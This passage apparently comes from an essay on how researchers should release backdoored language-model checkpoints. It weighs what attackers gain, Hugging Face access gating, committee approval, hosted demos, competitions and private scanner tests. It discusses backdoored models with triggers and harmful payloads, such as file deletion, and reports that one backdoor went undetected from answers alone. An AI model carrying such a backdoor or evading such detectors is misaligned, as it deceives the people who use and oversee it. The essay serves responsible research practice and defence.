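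An unskilled attacker also gains more from a checkpoint, as long as its payload is useful. He can rename the file and upload it again, but may not know how to change what it does, so AISLE's inert models would give him almost nothing. One of Russinovich's checkpoints would be ready to use. A finished attack program with simple instructions could help him as much as a checkpoint, so Cao and colleagues had good reason to withhold automated tools even though they published the mathematics.

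Capable attackers usually gain more from the recipe than from the checkpoint, because it lets them choose the model, trigger and payload to suit a particular victim. A published checkpoint has a known trigger and hash, so it is of little use against anyone who checks for them. If the model is very expensive to train, however, the checkpoint could save even a capable attacker a good deal of money.

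Gating is useful even though a determined attacker can rebuild the model, because it can keep out unskilled attackers. But it only does this if the researcher reads the access requests.

### Objections to gating

Gating gives the author power over other people's research, and the author may use it badly. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, hallowheart said they were at the Harbin Institute of Technology and wanted an image model from Meta for robotics research. After being rejected, they had to ask in a public discussion whether any information was missing. This one appeal shows how little an applicant may be told, though not why Meta refused or whether the refusal was wrong. An author who gates a backdoored model can publish the criteria in advance and give a reason for each refusal. Hugging Face's system allows up to 200 characters for the reason.

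Unequal access is harder to fix. A researcher with a university email address and a list of publications is easy to approve, but an independent researcher with neither may be just as competent. Authors could accept other evidence, such as earlier security reports or a short description of the planned experiment. They could also offer a version with an inert payload to applicants they cannot verify, and reserve the harmful version for people who show they need it. Some inequality would remain, but an inert version is enough for many detection experiments.

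Approval can be slow even when nobody objects to the applicant. In *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, Shao had permission from Meta's website but still couldn't open the Hugging Face repository. Another user replied that the two approvals were probably independent. A researcher can avoid most of this delay by promising a decision within a week and managing requests in one place. Automatic approval avoids it completely and is a reasonable choice for a labelled model with an inert payload.

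The effect on replication is more serious. An author who decides who may test a model can turn away the people most likely to find a mistake in the paper. Readers can check Russinovich's calculations against his published records, but they can't check whether the models behave as he reports. He also leaves open whether the backdoor survives further training with small adapters. An outside team could test this with much less compute if it had his checkpoints and didn't need to train its own. To reduce the risk of favouritism, an author can give the files to a second institution before publication and let it approve requests independently. Publishing the file's hash would let testers confirm that they had all used the same model.

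A gate with manual approval also stops working when nobody reads the requests. Doctoral students graduate and email addresses expire, but the repository stays up. An organisation's account is safer than a personal one because notifications go by default to the first five administrators. The author should also name a successor and set a date for reviewing the arrangement. Institutions can disappear too. When Huntr closed its open-source programme, it announced that any report it hadn't processed by 31 July 2026 would stay private and receive no further review. A researcher relying on Huntr to publish a finding would have had to find another route.

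### Approval by someone other than the author

A university with several backdoor projects could keep the models in a single collection and have a small committee decide who gets access. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a gate for collections, available to organisations on paid plans, in which one approval gives access to every repository in the collection, including ones added later. This saves a lot of administration, but someone approved for a model that prints a marker would also get access to a model added later that deletes files. Models with harmful payloads should go in a separate collection with its own approvals.

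The committee can review requests outside the hub. Meta at first handled requests for Llama 2 on its own website, and an organisation can use a script to pass its decisions to Hugging Face. The committee could ask applicants for the same kind of evidence as other research bodies do. *Request access to My-Gated-Model*, an example page on the hub, requires the applicant's affiliation and a certificate from CITI, a provider of research-ethics courses. The certificate proves that the applicant took a course, but not that they can store a dangerous model safely. It would be more useful to ask where the model will run and who else can reach it.

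Hugging Face could also approve users itself, but it currently leaves these decisions to authors. Central approval would spare researchers from applying separately to every author, and the company would already know who had applied if a copy appeared elsewhere. But its staff would have to judge research proposals in a specialised field, and a mistaken refusal would shut someone out of every model. Hugging Face would be better suited to a smaller role, in which it required authors to approve users manually for models with harmful payloads and heard appeals when an author refused or stopped answering.

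### Hosted demos and private tests

A hosted demo is usually better than a checkpoint for persuading the public. The researcher can put a warning beside every answer, and switching the demo off leaves no working copies behind. Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million apps, so this is an ordinary way to present a model. Running costs can be a problem, as they were for BadSeek, but a recording can replace the demo once public interest fades.

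A demo is weaker scientific evidence than published weights. Visitors can't tell whether an answer comes from altered weights or from a rule the researcher added on the server. They also can't examine the model's internal signals, which Russinovich's best detectors require. He found that someone who didn't know the trigger could not detect his backdoor from the model's answers alone. A demo cannot replace the checkpoint for people who build detectors that need internal signals, but the researcher could run their software on the hidden model at their request, as NIST did for the TrojAI teams.

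Competitions can also give many people access to a system without handing over its files. Huntr's *Stop Writing Reports, Start Breaking AI* announced a new format for June 2026 in which participants attack AI agents in isolated environments that the organiser runs, and software checks whether each attack has worked. These agents have security rules to break, not planted backdoors, but an organiser could offer a backdoored model in the same way. Participants would have a realistic target that they couldn't re-upload.

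A researcher who wants to know whether a hub's own checks detect a malicious file can ask the hub to run a private test, since neither a demo nor a competition would show this. The two sides would agree on the payload, who may open the repository, what to record and when to delete the file. The Politecnico di Milano team's request for permission shows that Hugging Face will at least consider such a proposal. The researcher should ask whether the scanners treat private and gated repositories like public ones. If they don't, the result might not apply to public ones, but the hub's staff can run the scanners they use on public repositories directly on the file and let the researcher publish the results.
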